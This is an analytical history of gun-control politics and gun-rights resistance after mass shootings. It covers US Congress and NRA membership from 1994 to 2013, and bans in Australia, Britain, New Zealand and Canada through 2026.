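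*The Impact of Political Interests in the 1994 and 1996 Congressional Elections* (Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua, 2004) modeled the vote in contested House races. It found that an NRA endorsement helped candidates in 1994, mainly Republicans challenging sitting Democrats, and that districts with many NRA members also swung toward those challengers. The effects were much smaller in 1996. Most earlier research had found that interest groups hardly affect election results.

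The journalist Paul Waldman used their result to estimate how many seats the NRA's endorsement could have decided. The endorsement added about two percentage points to a Republican challenger's vote share and usually took the same amount from the opponent, so it could have decided a race that the challenger won by up to four points. In *The Myth Of NRA Dominance Part III*, Waldman counted 12 Republican challengers who won by four points or less, nine of them with the NRA's endorsement. Republicans gained 54 seats by his count and needed 41 to take the House, so the gun issue would have had to decide at least 14 races to give them the majority. Clinton's figure of 15 to 20 would just be enough, but Waldman's nine would not.

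But nine isn't a true upper limit, because it measures only what the endorsement added. Many gun owners probably needed no endorsement to vote against a supporter of the ban. Kenny and colleagues' finding about districts with many members also suggests this.

The other difficulty is that the ban was unpopular in places where nearly everything Clinton did was unpopular. A Hoover Institution analysis covered Democrats in districts where he had won less than 40% of the vote in 1992. Of those who backed his positions most often, 63% lost, while none of those who backed him less than 60% of the time did. Clinton's program also included a tax increase and a failed health care plan, which his own pollster thought had hurt more than anything else. The same members tended to support all of it, so a count of defeats can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the rest.

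The Democrats probably lost some seats over guns, perhaps a dozen, but guns alone probably did not lose them the House. Most politicians concluded that they had. The historian Russell Riley, quoted by the Miller Center, calls Clinton's victory on the ban "an enduring cautionary tale" about the dangers of taking on gun control. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, promised that while he held the office "no gun control legislation is going to move," according to The Opportunity Agenda. In March 1996 the House voted to repeal the ban, nine days after the massacre at Dunblane in Scotland. The Senate never took up the repeal. Dunblane led Britain to outlaw most handguns, and Australia banned many rifles the same year, after the Port Arthur massacre. Despite Gingrich's promise, Congress also barred people convicted of misdemeanor domestic violence from having guns that year.

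### Columbine and the Denver meeting

The NRA had powerful allies in Congress after 1994, but it was losing members. In April 1995 it called federal agents "jackbooted government thugs" in a fundraising letter. A week later, a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. Former president George H. W. Bush resigned from the NRA in protest over the letter, and about half a million members left.

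That number became public only through secret recordings of NRA leaders, which NPR described in *A secret tape made after Columbine shows the NRA's evolution on school shootings*. On April 20, 1999, two students killed twelve other students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Littleton, Colorado. The NRA's annual convention was ten days away in nearby Denver. On a conference call the day after the shooting, the group's leaders sounded frightened. An adviser, Angus McQueen, reminded them of the half million members the NRA had lost after Oklahoma City. The lobbyist Jim Baker said, "I think this will be worse."

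After Columbine, NRA officials considered canceling their annual meeting. One of them, Jim Land, argued that "if we tuck tail and run, we're going to be accepting responsibility." They also discussed a million-dollar fund for the victims, but worried that people would take it as an admission of guilt. They talked about dropping the exhibition hall and holding only the members' meeting, though Wayne LaPierre warned that the people most likely to come to that were "the nuts." In the end they held a much smaller convention, with thousands of protesters outside.

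Heston, by then the NRA's president, told the members that the news media needed a villain and wanted the NRA "to play the heavy in their drama of packaged grief." His speech gave no sign that the leaders had nearly stayed home. The recordings also show how much the rest of the coalition depended on the NRA's leaders. Baker expected the gun industry to do "whatever we ask them to do," and LaPierre said that a senior Republican senator's office had secretly asked for talking points. The NRA could supply these within days of a shooting, which made it very useful to nervous politicians.

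### The gun-show bill

A friend of the Columbine killers had bought three of their four guns at a gun show from private sellers, whom federal law did not require to run background checks. Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey proposed requiring a check for every gun-show sale. On May 20, a month after the shooting, the Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Al Gore cast the deciding vote in favor.

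The House argued mostly over how long a background check could take. Under the Senate's version, officials had up to three business days to finish a check that turned up a possible problem. Gun shows usually run over a weekend, so a buyer might have to wait until the show had closed. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat and former NRA board member, proposed a limit of 24 hours, and the House adopted it by 218 votes to 211. Later that day, June 18, it rejected the gun bill by 280 to 147, because supporters of gun control thought it was now too weak while many Republicans still thought it too strict.

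That left the Senate's version, which went to a committee of both chambers and never came out. The Washington Times (2000) reported a year later that the effort had been "stalled for months." The NRA had persuaded a House majority to weaken the House bill, which both sides then voted down. The Nation's *The NRA Wants You* called the result a "masterful coup," since public demand for action was then at its height.

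### The Million Mom March and the 2000 election

Donna Dees-Thomases, a public relations consultant and mother, had never run a political campaign when she set out to organize a march on Washington. The march gave gun control, at least for a day, the mass movement that Goss had found it lacked. On Mother's Day in May 2000, hundreds of thousands of people came to the National Mall, and others gathered in 73 more cities, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Million Mom March*.

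The marchers asked for much more than the bill stuck in Congress. Dees-Thomases called licensing and registration "the foundation of sane gun laws." The NRA had warned its members about registration since 1934. A smaller group, the Second Amendment Sisters, held a counterprotest a few blocks away. Even in the week after the march, a majority of Americans had a favorable opinion of the NRA, according to Gallup's *Majority of Americans Have Favorable Opinion of the National Rifle Association*.

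The NRA met in Charlotte, North Carolina, that same week. Heston held up an antique flintlock rifle and said that Gore, now the Democratic candidate for president, would have to take it "from my cold, dead hands." Gore had never proposed confiscating guns (West Hawaii Today, 2021). The NRA said it spent $20 million on the 2000 elections (NRA-ILA, *What Is The Gun Lobby?*, 2001).

When Gore lost his home state of Tennessee, and with it the presidency, many Democrats blamed the gun issue again. The evidence for this is weaker than it is for 1994. Waldman cites a survey of more than 1,000 Tennesseans during the campaign in which 60% wanted the federal government to do more to restrict the kinds of guns people could buy. Tennessee had been moving toward the Republicans for years, and Gore won Pennsylvania and Michigan, which have many hunters. But the election was so close that almost anything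 could have decided it, including guns.

### What each side had left in 2001

Within a year of the march, its organization lost most of its funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mom Marches On to Keep Ban on Weapons*. It laid off 30 of its 35 paid staff. About 100 people came to its Washington rally on Mother's Day 2001, according to *Not Quite a Million Moms* (Kopel, 2001). Kopel is a gun-rights writer, but he took the count from CNN. The organization merged with the Brady organization that year. Even so, it left behind 67 local chapters and some new state laws. New York's Republican governor signed a set of gun laws three months after the march, according to Brady.

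The NRA ended the same two years with plenty of money and a friendly president. The size of its membership is less certain. In the autumn of 2000, the Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted an NRA spokeswoman who claimed a record 4 million members and said that gun owners felt blamed for every crime. Little Green Footballs' *Does the NRA Really Have 4 Million Members?* collects other figures, including some that the *Denver Post* and other newspapers printed in 2001.

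| Date | NRA members | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 3.7 million | Newspaper reports |
| 1998 | 2.6 million | Newspaper reports |
| Autumn 2000 | 4 million | NRA spokeswoman |
| March 2001 | 2 million | *Denver Post* |
| Later in 2001 | 3 million | Two other newspapers |
| Later in 2001 | 4.5 million | NRA spokesman |

The NRA's own figures imply that it gained at least 1.4 million members after 1998, but the lowest newspaper figure implies that it shrank. The NRA had reason to exaggerate, though its fundraising suggests that it did grow somewhat. By the end of February 2000, its PAC had raised $5.5 million and was on course to raise more than ever before, according to The Nation. Columbine, the bills that followed and a presidential election all came within nineteen months, so even a reliable membership count would not show which of them led people to join.

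The NRA's recovery is the best example of hardening in this period, though with qualifications. Its leaders had expected to lose members after Columbine, as they had after Oklahoma City. But in 1995 the public was angry about the NRA's own statements, and no new gun bill had a chance in the Republican Congress, whereas in 1999 members knew that the Senate had already passed one.

### Colorado and Oregon vote

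Voters in two states, Colorado and Oregon, made background checks at gun shows law. Colorado's legislature had rejected the checks after Columbine, although the Republican governor supported them. Campaigners, including the father of a boy killed at the school, collected signatures to put the question on the ballot. In November 2000, about 70% of voters in Colorado and 62% in Oregon approved the checks.

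Colorado voted for Bush on the same day, so many people must have voted for both the candidate the NRA preferred and a law it opposed. That makes it hard to argue that voters had turned against gun control. A ballot measure removes much of the advantage that a committed minority has in a legislature. A gun owner who has written ten letters gets one vote, the same as someone who has never thought about gun shows before and finds the measure reasonable. A committee also can't delay the measure until people lose interest.

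Some legislatures also acted. California tightened its assault-weapons ban in 1999, and Governor Gray Davis sawed a pistol in half at the signing, according to J. The Jewish News of Northern California. The pistol was the same model that gunmen had used at 101 California Street and at Columbine.

### The ban lapses and gun makers get a shield

Bush had promised in his 2000 campaign to renew the federal ban (UPI, 2004), and the Million Mom March returned to Washington in 2004 to press him to keep that promise. About 3,000 people came this time, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Second, smaller Million Mom March rallies for gun controls*.

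The ban's record gave its supporters little evidence to defend it with. Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impact of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, a study for the Justice Department, found that criminals had rarely used the banned guns even before 1994. The law therefore could not have changed the overall rate of gun crime by much. Its defenders argued that it reduced deaths in mass shootings, but researchers still disagree about whether it did.

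The NRA also wanted Congress to pass a bill that year to stop lawsuits against gun makers over the cost of gun violence. New Orleans, Chicago and dozens of other local governments had filed such suits since 1998. In March 2004, senators attached two amendments to the bill, one renewing the assault-weapons ban and one requiring checks at gun shows. The ban's renewal passed 52 to 47. The NRA then asked its allies to vote against the amended bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. The House never voted on a renewal, Bush did not press for one, and the ban expired on September 13.

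The NRA lost nothing by waiting. Republicans gained four Senate seats that November, and in October 2005 Bush signed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act without either amendment. The act blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes others commit with their products, with exceptions for defective guns and for companies that knowingly break gun sales laws. In 2004, the maker and the seller of the rifle used in the 2002 Washington sniper attacks had agreed to pay victims' families and survivors about $2.5 million. After the act passed, such families had a much harder time bringing lawsuits.

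## 1996 to 2026: mass shootings that led to bans in other countries

After massacres in early 1996, Australia and Britain each banned far more kinds of guns than the American assault-weapons ban covered. Both kept their bans, while the American one expired in 2004. New Zealand and Canada followed with bans in 2019 and 2020. People often cite these countries to show that a terrible enough shooting can change the law. But gun owners organized there too, and in New Zealand they have since won some of what they wanted.

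### Port Arthur, Australia, 1996

On April 28, 1996, Martin Bryant killed 35 people and wounded 23 at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. John Howard, a conservative, had been prime minister for less than two months. According to SBS's *How Howard changed Australia's gun laws*, he asked himself "what's the point of having a huge majority" if he did nothing with it.

Howard needed the states' agreement despite his majority in the federal parliament, because the states make most Australian gun law. The police ministers of every state and territory agreed on a set of reforms on May 10, only 12 days after the massacre. The governments finalized the National Firearms Agreement about four months after the shooting, according to the National Archives of Australia.

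The agreement banned semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns and required owners to register every gun. Applicants for a license had to give a genuine reason for owning a firearm, and self-defense did not count. *The main reforms* explains that the government paid owners the market value of their banned guns and funded the payments by increasing the Medicare levy, a tax that helps fund health care. Owners surrendered about 700,000 guns, according to EBSCO's *Port Arthur massacre (Australia)*.

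The ministers could move so fast partly because few of the reforms were new. Campaigners had advocated nearly all of them for years, according to The Conversation's *The arguments that carried Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*. Port Arthur was also Australia's 13th massacre in 18 years with at least five victims killed. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding that policy windows tend to open after experience with a problem has built up.

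Farmers, hunters and sporting shooters held rallies around the country, and Howard wore a bulletproof vest to speak at one public meeting. Conservative state governments also disliked the measures. The pro-gun groups had often voted for Howard's coalition because it had supported them, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Port Arthur massacre*. Now the coalition was taking their guns, with the Labor opposition's support. Some gun owners turned to One Nation, a new right-wing party that won 11 seats in Queensland's 1998 state election, though guns were only one of its voters' grievances.

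The Australian gun-rights coalition broke apart in 1996 because its own allies passed the reform. The main bans are still in force, but Australians have bought so many legal guns since 1996 that they now own a record four million, more than at the time of the Port Arthur massacre, according to The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026).

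### Dunblane, Britain, 1996

On March 13, 1996, Thomas Hamilton killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland, using handguns he owned legally. Britain had already banned most semi-automatic rifles after a gunman killed 16 people in Hungerford in 1987, so the debate after Dunblane was about handguns.

Britain took much longer than Australia. The Conservative government waited for a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold an inquiry, and he reported in October. Cullen did not recommend a complete handgun ban, but the government went further than his recommendations and banned all handguns above .22 caliber. The law received royal assent in February 1997, more than 11 months after the shooting. Labour won the general election that May, and Parliament banned most of the remaining handguns in November. Owners handed in about 162,000 pistols and revolvers and received compensation.

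Public anger lasted through the delay because bereaved families and local parents campaigned for a ban. More than 700,000 people signed the Snowdrop petition, named for the only flower in bloom at the time of the killings. Pistol shooters formed the Sportsman's Association and held their own protests. In Parliament, Conservative members of the Home Affairs Committee had also come out against a ban that summer.

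But only about 57,000 people legally owned handguns, roughly one Briton in a thousand. Most farmers and hunters used shotguns and rifles, which the new laws did not affect. The total handgun ban was as sweeping as the demands that Goss thinks hurt American gun-control groups, but it threatened very few Britons. The ban still applies in England, Scotland and Wales.

### Christchurch, New Zealand, 2019

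New Zealand passed its ban faster than either country. On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern, of the Labour Party, announced a ban on military-style semi-automatic guns. "Our history changed forever," she said, in a speech quoted by Charlton (2019). "Now, our laws will too." The ban used Australia's 1996 reforms as a template.

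Parliament passed the ban on April 10, 26 days after the shooting, by 119 votes to 1. The lone opponent was the only member from ACT, a small party that favors less government. Owners turned in about 56,000 guns in the buyback that followed.

A second law, in June 2020, set up a registry of all guns and declared that owning one was a privilege, as Scoop's *A New Firearms System Focused On Safety* describes. National, the main conservative party, had voted for the ban but opposed this law. Nicole McKee, spokesperson for a gun owners' council, entered Parliament for ACT later that year. After the 2023 election, ACT joined a National-led government and McKee became the minister responsible for firearms law.

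McKee set out to replace the whole Arms Act of 1983. She told Parliament in December 2025 that politicians had rushed through earlier changes "in moments of political panic," according to Scoop's *Arms Bill — First Reading*. SSAA's *Brand New Firearm Legislation for New Zealand* reports that the government received 8,500 submissions. The New Zealand Deerstalkers' Association's *Arms Bill Passes Third Reading in Parliament* (2026) credits gun owners' submissions with a good number of practical fixes in the final act. The act passed on July 29, 2026, and most of it took effect on September 23.

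The rewrite of New Zealand's gun law created an independent committee to review licensing decisions and limited what information the regulator could demand for the registry. It also tightened some rules and barred gang members from holding a license. Seven years after Christchurch, it left in place the 2019 ban, which nearly every party had voted for. McKee, the gun owners' former spokesperson who led the rewrite, had proposed a narrow exemption to let long-standing members of shooting clubs compete with restricted guns, but National rejected it, according to ACT New Zealand's *Arms Act replacement*.

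### Canada after the Nova Scotia shooting

Canada announced a ban sooner than New Zealand passed one, but has had far more trouble carrying it out. A man killed 22 people in Nova Scotia on April 18 and 19, 2020. Twelve days later, on May 1, the Liberal government banned about 1,500 models and variants of guns, including the AR-15. The Liberals had promised a ban in the 2019 election, and they imposed it by cabinet order, without a vote in Parliament.

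Ottawa added more guns to its ban in 2024 and 2025, and the list now covers more than 2,500. The buyback came slowly. A pilot collected 25 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Pilot*. Individual owners could not declare their guns until January 2026, almost six years after the shooting. Khan (2026) reported in *Feds end firearms buyback program after 67K declared* that 37,869 of them had declared about 67,000 guns by the end of March. The government had set aside money for 136,000. Including guns from businesses, the total reached 142,000 by June, though this counts guns that owners had declared but not yet handed over.

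Nobody knows what share of the banned guns that is. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights (CCFR), which leads the resistance, claims that the bans affect more than two million. The government cannot easily check, because a Conservative government abolished the registry of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, and many of the guns now banned had been in that category. The registry came from the Firearms Act of 1995, which Canadian campaigners had won after a man murdered 14 women at a Montreal engineering school in 1989. *Debating Gun Control in Canada and the United States* points out that their success is a problem for anyone who uses Olson's theory to explain the weakness of American gun-control groups, since Canadians could also have left the campaigning to others.

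The CCFR's methods resemble the NRA's. After the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in March to hear the group's challenge to the ban, Wilson's *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (2026) urged owners who had declared guns to back out and "hold the line with the rest of us." The same appeal offered donors a chance to win one of 100 guns for every $20 they gave. In their written argument to the Court, the CCFR and the other challengers described the affected owners as "farmers, veterans, competitive athletes, Indigenous harvesters and neighbours," according to paNOW's *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026). This identity framing covers many more people than the ban does. Federal lawyers estimate that only 3% to 5% of gun owners had any of the guns banned in 2020.

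Some hunters worry about Canada's gun ban even though it hasn't directly affected them. Darrel Nasogaluak, a board member of a hunters' and trappers' committee in Tuktoyaktuk, in the far north, didn't think the ban had directly affected hunters there. But he told Bulowski (2026), in *Supreme Court to have final say on federal firearms ban*, that he feared the government would keep adding guns to the list without consulting their owners. The NRA made a similar prediction about rifles in 1934. Canada's list has grown by about a thousand models.

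The Supreme Court heard the case on November 9 and 10, 2026, with Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario supporting the challengers, and has not yet ruled. Two lower courts upheld the ban. The challengers argue, among other things, that Parliament should decide matters this important (Otis, 2026, *Opponents of assault-style firearm ban reach 'end of the line'*). The government avoided a fight in Parliament in 2020 by using a cabinet order, but this gave opponents their best legal argument. Owners may keep the banned guns, but not use them, until 90 days after the ruling.

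### Bondi Beach, Australia, 2025

On December 14, 2025, a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father legally owned six guns, although counterterrorism officials already knew of the son. Sydney's state, New South Wales, passed new gun laws ten days after the attack. They limited most owners to four guns, and farmers and sporting shooters to ten. They also shortened licenses from five years to two and reclassified some weapons.

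At first, the response resembled that of 1996. Chapman (2026), in *NSW Opposition leader Kellie Sloane claims “farmers and sporting shooters” not risks*, recalls that the state's major parties quickly united behind reform, as they had after Port Arthur. The federal government also offered to share the cost of a buyback with any state that joined.

The agreement did not last a year. New South Wales joined the buyback only in August 2026, and the Australian Capital Territory was the only other jurisdiction to do so. Queensland, Victoria, South Australia and the Northern Territory declined, while Tasmania pursued its own scheme. In September the opposition Liberals in New South Wales promised to freeze the buyback and scrap the limits for farmers and competition shooters who could show a need for more guns. Their leader, Kellie Sloane, said the Labor government had rushed the law through without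 proper consultation. The police minister called this a "stunning backflip" and noted that One Nation was campaigning for repeal, according to The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026).

The buyback opened in New South Wales on November 2. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reports that owners could eventually return up to 274,000 guns but had booked appointments for only 2,430 before it began. Eleven days later, a parliamentary inquiry heard evidence on a bill to repeal the new laws. Leon Elski, who had shielded his eight-year-old daughter with his body during the attack, supported tighter checks. Graham Park, president of the Shooters Union, said the government had "picked an easy target and an easy answer" instead of dealing with extremism. The Queenslander's *‘Something has failed’* (2026) reports that the Australian Jewish Association also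 supported repeal. The state votes in March 2027, so a new government may inherit the laws early in the buyback.

### American slogans in other countries

Some of this resistance uses American slogans and arguments. *Guns don't kill people; people do* (Overton, 2026) traces how that slogan spread from the United States to campaigns against gun laws around the world. Němcová, in *Locked and loaded*, studied Czech politicians and gun-rights advocates, including their opposition to a European Union directive restricting gun ownership. The politicians and advocates adapted some American arguments to local conditions and repeated others almost word for word.

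The NRA has sometimes helped directly by advising gun-rights groups in Brazil, Canada and Australia, according to WHYY's *NRA has history of advising gun rights groups outside US*. A documentary broadcast in March 2019 showed that One Nation officials had met NRA representatives while seeking money to weaken Australia's gun laws. The NRA representatives had discussed what to say after a mass shooting.

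The gun-rights side won its biggest victory abroad in Brazil, where 64% of voters in a 2005 referendum rejected a ban on selling guns to civilians. Overlawyered's *Gun rights, in many languages* (2006) took the result as evidence that "talk of individual rights is not just something for Americans." Ballot measures do not always favor one side, since Colorado and Oregon voters approved background checks at gun shows in 2000. But Brazilians were being asked to accept a much bigger change, an end to nearly all legal gun sales.

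Gun owners in other countries can become angry about gun bans without the NRA's help, even if they borrow its slogans. Australian farmers complained in 1996 that they should not lose their guns because of one murderer, and Park made much the same complaint in 2026. The NRA can, however, supply them with wording it has already used in the United States.

### Comparison with the United States

The table compares these cases with the United States in 2013, when the background-check bill failed after Sandy Hook. The household figures are rough estimates based on surveys and license counts.

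| Case | Households with guns | Constitutional right to guns | Standing organization | Position of the main conservative party | Veto points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | About 40% | Yes | NRA, with millions of members | Mostly opposed | Both chambers, the 60-vote rule, the president and the courts |
| Australia, 1996 | About 15% | No | Shooters' associations | Led the reform | Every state government |
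| Britain, 1996–97 | Under 5% | No | Shooting associations | Led the first ban | Few |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 10–15% | No | Hunting groups and a gun owners' council | Supported the ban | One chamber |
| Canada, 2020 | About 15% | No | CCFR and others | Opposed | None for the order itself, then the courts |
| New South Wales, 2025–26 | Under 10% | No | Shooters' associations | Supported, then reversed | State parliament, then a repeal bill |

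The United States is the only country in the table with either high gun ownership or a constitutional right to own guns, and it has both, so their effects are hard to separate. Norway helps a little, because perhaps three in ten households there have a gun but there is no constitutional right to one. After a gunman murdered 69 people on the island of Utøya in 2011, Norway did not agree to ban most semi-automatic rifles until 2018, and the ban began only in 2021. Widespread ownership may therefore slow reform even where there is no constitutional right that a court could use to strike it down. One country is weak evidence, though, and Norway did eventually pass its ban.

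The American record also suggests that the NRA did not need the legal force of the Second Amendment to succeed. Its 2004 and 2005 victories in Congress came before the Supreme Court first recognized an individual right to own a gun, in 2008. Belief in that right may have mattered well before the courts enforced it.

Gun owners in all of these countries had a standing organization, so having one does not distinguish the United States either. The NRA's size might, but a country with more gun owners can support a larger association, so these cases cannot separate the effect of the organization from the effect of the number of owners.

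Veto points explain how quickly governments acted better than they explain the backlash. New Zealand's single chamber passed a ban in less than a month. Canada's cabinet didn't need a vote, yet organized resistance there has lasted more than six years. In Australia in 1996, Howard needed every state to agree, and they did in 12 days. In 2026, most of Australia is outside the new buyback because states are free to refuse.

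Party alignment is the easiest of the five to isolate, because it changed within countries while most of the others stayed about the same. In Australia in 1996, angry gun owners had no major party to turn to. After Bondi, Labor governments led the reform, and the Liberals in New South Wales eventually sided with its critics. In New Zealand, the ban that National supported has survived intact, while the registry it opposed has been partly scaled back. California fits this pattern too, since a Republican governor backed its 1989 ban and the law is still in force.

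However, party support may itself depend on how many people a law affects. New Zealand's registry applied to every gun owner, while its ban applied only to some. The limits after Bondi affect about 18% of license holders in New South Wales, many of whom own only ordinary hunting guns. Politicians had more to gain by defending these owners than by defending Britain's few pistol shooters. But Australia's 1996 ban survived even though it also affected many people, who gave up about 700,000 guns. Howard's party had backed reform and continued to back it when the rallies began.

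## 2007 to 2013: Virginia Tech, Sandy Hook and the membership surge

In the 2000s, Congress passed one gun law after a mass shooting with almost no fight, because both parties and the NRA supported it. On April 16, 2007, a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech, a university in Blacksburg, Virginia. His mental health history should have stopped him from buying guns, but according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, a licensed dealer could sell to him because the record of it was missing at the time.

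### Virginia Tech and the records law

The bill that followed addressed missing records by offering states money to send better information to the federal background check system and penalizing those that kept refusing. It applied only to people whom federal law already barred from owning guns. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, told members in *Clearing the Air on the Instant Check Bill (H.R. 2640)* (2007) that errors in the records had long delayed honest buyers. It promised to turn against the bill if anyone amended it into a gun control "wish list."

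The NRA gained a lot in return for its support. The final law prohibited the FBI from charging a fee for checks and required agencies to remove outdated records. It also gave people who had lost their gun rights over mental illness a way to regain them. NRA-ILA's *Senate Passes NICS Improvement Act, House Concurs* (2008) called the result "a win for American gun owners." Senator Charles Schumer, a longtime supporter of gun control, said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *NICS Improvement Amendments Act of 2007* that he was proud that both the Brady organization and the NRA backed the bill. President Bush signed it in January 2008.

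Two gun-control groups, the Violence Policy Center and the Coalition to Stop Gun Violence, disliked the NRA's additions to the bill. Some gun-rights groups warned that the bill would take gun rights away from thousands of people. The NRA usually alarmed gun owners about new bills, but it spent that summer reassuring them about this one. NRA-ILA's *H.R. 2640, the "NICS Improvement Amendments Act"* (2007) denied the gun-rights groups' claim. When members asked whether veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder would lose their guns, the NRA explained that a doctor's diagnosis would not disqualify them.

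NRA membership probably did not triple in 2007, even though The Trace (2016) reports that dues jumped from $71.7 million in 2006 to $228.6 million in 2007, when Democrats had just taken control of Congress. The Daily Herald's *Does NRA really have 4.5 million members?* (2013) puts the circulation of the NRA's member magazines at only 2.8 million in 2008. Circulation rose to 3.5 million by 2010, after Barack Obama's election, although he had not pushed a major gun bill. It fell by about 400,000 over the next two years. The prospect of gun control was apparently enough to attract members, but many of them did not stay.

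### The week after Sandy Hook

The NRA "largely disappeared from public comment" for a week after the massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, on December 14, 2012, WBUR (2012) reported. It issued only a short statement of sorrow, on December 18. Gun-control advocates were already campaigning for new laws, and on December 19 Obama announced that Vice President Joe Biden would lead a task force to propose some.

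Fox News' *NRA sees rise in membership after Connecticut school shooting* quotes an unnamed NRA source who, citing an internal memo, said the group had gained an average of 8,000 members a day since the Sandy Hook massacre. After Columbine, the NRA's leaders had expected to lose members. If the memo was right, tens of thousands of people joined after Sandy Hook before Wayne LaPierre had made any public argument, presumably because they expected new gun laws.

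LaPierre spoke on Friday, December 21, at a Washington press conference where reporters could not ask questions. In the full transcript, included in American Hunter's *NRA Proposes National School Safety Program* (2012), he calls on Congress to pay for armed police in every school. He blames gun-free school zones, violent video games and the news media for encouraging killers, and says that only "a good guy with a gun" can stop a bad one.

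Democrats in Congress immediately criticized the idea, according to GBH's *Democrats Slam NRA's Response To School Shooting* (2012), and HuffPost mentioned isolated reports of NRA members quitting. But in an NRA (2013) poll of 1,000 members that January, 82% favored armed security in every school. The proposal let them support a response to the massacre that put no new limits on their guns.

### The appeal to gun owners

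LaPierre then asked gun owners to help the NRA grow. *NRA's Wayne LaPierre* (2013), from Media Matters, a site critical of the NRA, quotes a February op-ed in which he announced a four-year "resistance movement." He urged members to keep their memberships active and to sign up their children and hunting friends.

In *Why America's Gun Owners Must Stand And Fight*, published on April 1, LaPierre (2013) told readers that "you and your freedom are in danger." He argued that universal background checks would create a register of every gun they owned and that registration led to confiscation. He ended by asking nonmembers to join the NRA and members to renew, upgrade or give money.

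Many members already believed this. In the NRA's January poll, 73% agreed that Obama's ultimate goal was to confiscate many guns that were then legal, 93% opposed a national gun registry, and 92% opposed banning all gun sales between private citizens. The NRA did not ask about requiring background checks for those sales, the proposal that came closest to passing.

### How many people joined?

The NRA's membership claims grew quickly after Sandy Hook. In early January, it said more than 100,000 people had joined in 18 days, raising its membership from 4.1 million to 4.2 million, according to Reason's *NRA Membership Jumps After Sandy Hook Shooting*. It wanted to reach 5 million before the gun debate was over. In mid-January, it told reporters that 250,000 people had joined in a month, for a total of 4.25 million, according to Talking Points Memo. Two weeks later, it claimed about 500,000 new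 members, according to Talking Points Memo's *NRA Claims It's Added 500,000 New Members Since Newtown*. In May, LaPierre said membership had reached a record 5 million, according to CNN reporter Davidsen.

These claims are hard to reconcile. A gain of 100,000 in 18 days is about 5,600 a day, well below the claimed 8,000. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 in two weeks would have required almost 18,000 new members a day. The NRA also had a record of overcounting. Mother Jones' *Does the NRA Really Have 4 Million Members?* (2013) reports that an NRA board member said in the late 1990s that many of its million life members were dead.

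Magazine circulation provides a partial check, because membership includes a choice of one of three main magazines. In the second half of 2012 the three had a combined circulation of 3,111,169, slightly less than a year earlier. The NRA's spokesman told The Daily Herald that another 600,000 members took no magazine and 200,000 had digital subscriptions, although the NRA had reported no digital subscriptions to the auditors. Even with both groups, the total was just under 4 million. But these numbers are too early to include the surge, because the NRA drew up the mailing list for its December issues in October.

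The audit for late 2013 shows that circulation of the NRA's main magazine rose 29.3%, or roughly half a million copies, to about 2.2 million, according to American Rifleman (2014). Some of the added readers may have switched from another NRA magazine. The NRA said its total membership grew by 25% that year, which would have taken it from 4 million to 5 million.

The NRA's tax returns are the best evidence because it signed them under penalty of perjury. The table compares its returns for 2012 and 2013.

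| Item | 2012 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member dues | $108.0 million | $175.6 million | +63% |
| Total revenue | $256.3 million | $348.0 million | +36% |
| Payments to InfoCision, a firm that recruited members and processed memberships | $15.9 million | $25.4 million | +60% |
| Spending on the lobbying arm's programs | $17.3 million | $27.6 million | +59% |
| Net assets at year's end | $11.2 million | $74.9 million | More than sixfold |

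The extra $67.6 million in dues came from a great many people, but how many depends on which memberships they bought. At the usual annual price of $35, the money would cover about 1.9 million memberships. But the NRA was also selling life memberships for $300, down from $1,000, and at that price it would cover only about 225,000. Some of the money came from existing members who upgraded. A gain of a million members is therefore plausible but unproven.

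Dues fell to $128 million in 2014. That was still 19% more than in 2012, but the NRA had kept only about 30% of the increase. The 30% figure probably understates how many recruits stayed, because someone who bought a life membership in 2013 owed nothing in 2014.

Later figures also suggest that much of the growth lasted. Political Wire's *The NRA Has Lost More Than a Million Members* (2023) cites internal documents that put membership at 4 million in 2012. The Trace (2023) reports that membership then stayed around 5 million for much of the next decade. The NRA grew stronger after Sandy Hook, but by less than its 2013 income suggests.

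### How a membership drive works

A gun owner who is frightened in December can help the NRA in April only if the NRA can still reach them, and membership drives make that possible. After Sandy Hook, the NRA offered annual memberships for as little as $20, cheap enough to buy on impulse. Gun companies have sometimes paid for the first year, as in 2008, when Browning, Beretta and others offered free memberships to people who bought their products.

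The NRA can then add the new member to its mailing list. NRA Watch's *NRA Bankruptcy Proceedings* describes internal documents about a database with 96.2 million records of people and addresses, including prospects who had never joined. The database also recorded nearly 1.5 billion letters and calls to members. The NRA tested different telephone scripts, including one called "NY Attack" that had "done very well."

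Most members sign up for a year at a time, so the NRA has to persuade them to renew. In an ordinary year, renewals matter more than new members. In the first 11 months of 2022, when the NRA was shrinking, 781,500 people renewed and 289,950 joined, according to The Trace. So someone who joined in a panic for $20 may pay dues for years, especially if legislators keep proposing gun bills.

Members' accounts fit this pattern. PA Post's *Why one gun owner decided to finally join the NRA* (2019) describes Frank Menendez, a welder from Long Island who had refused to join for years because he thought the NRA's Denver meeting after Columbine was disrespectful. He joined in 2019 because he felt that people had begun to treat ordinary gun owners as bad people. D. Fischer, a Pennsylvania laborer, had joined while Obama was pushing for a ban on assault-style weapons, but by 2019 he was less worried about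 losing his gun rights.

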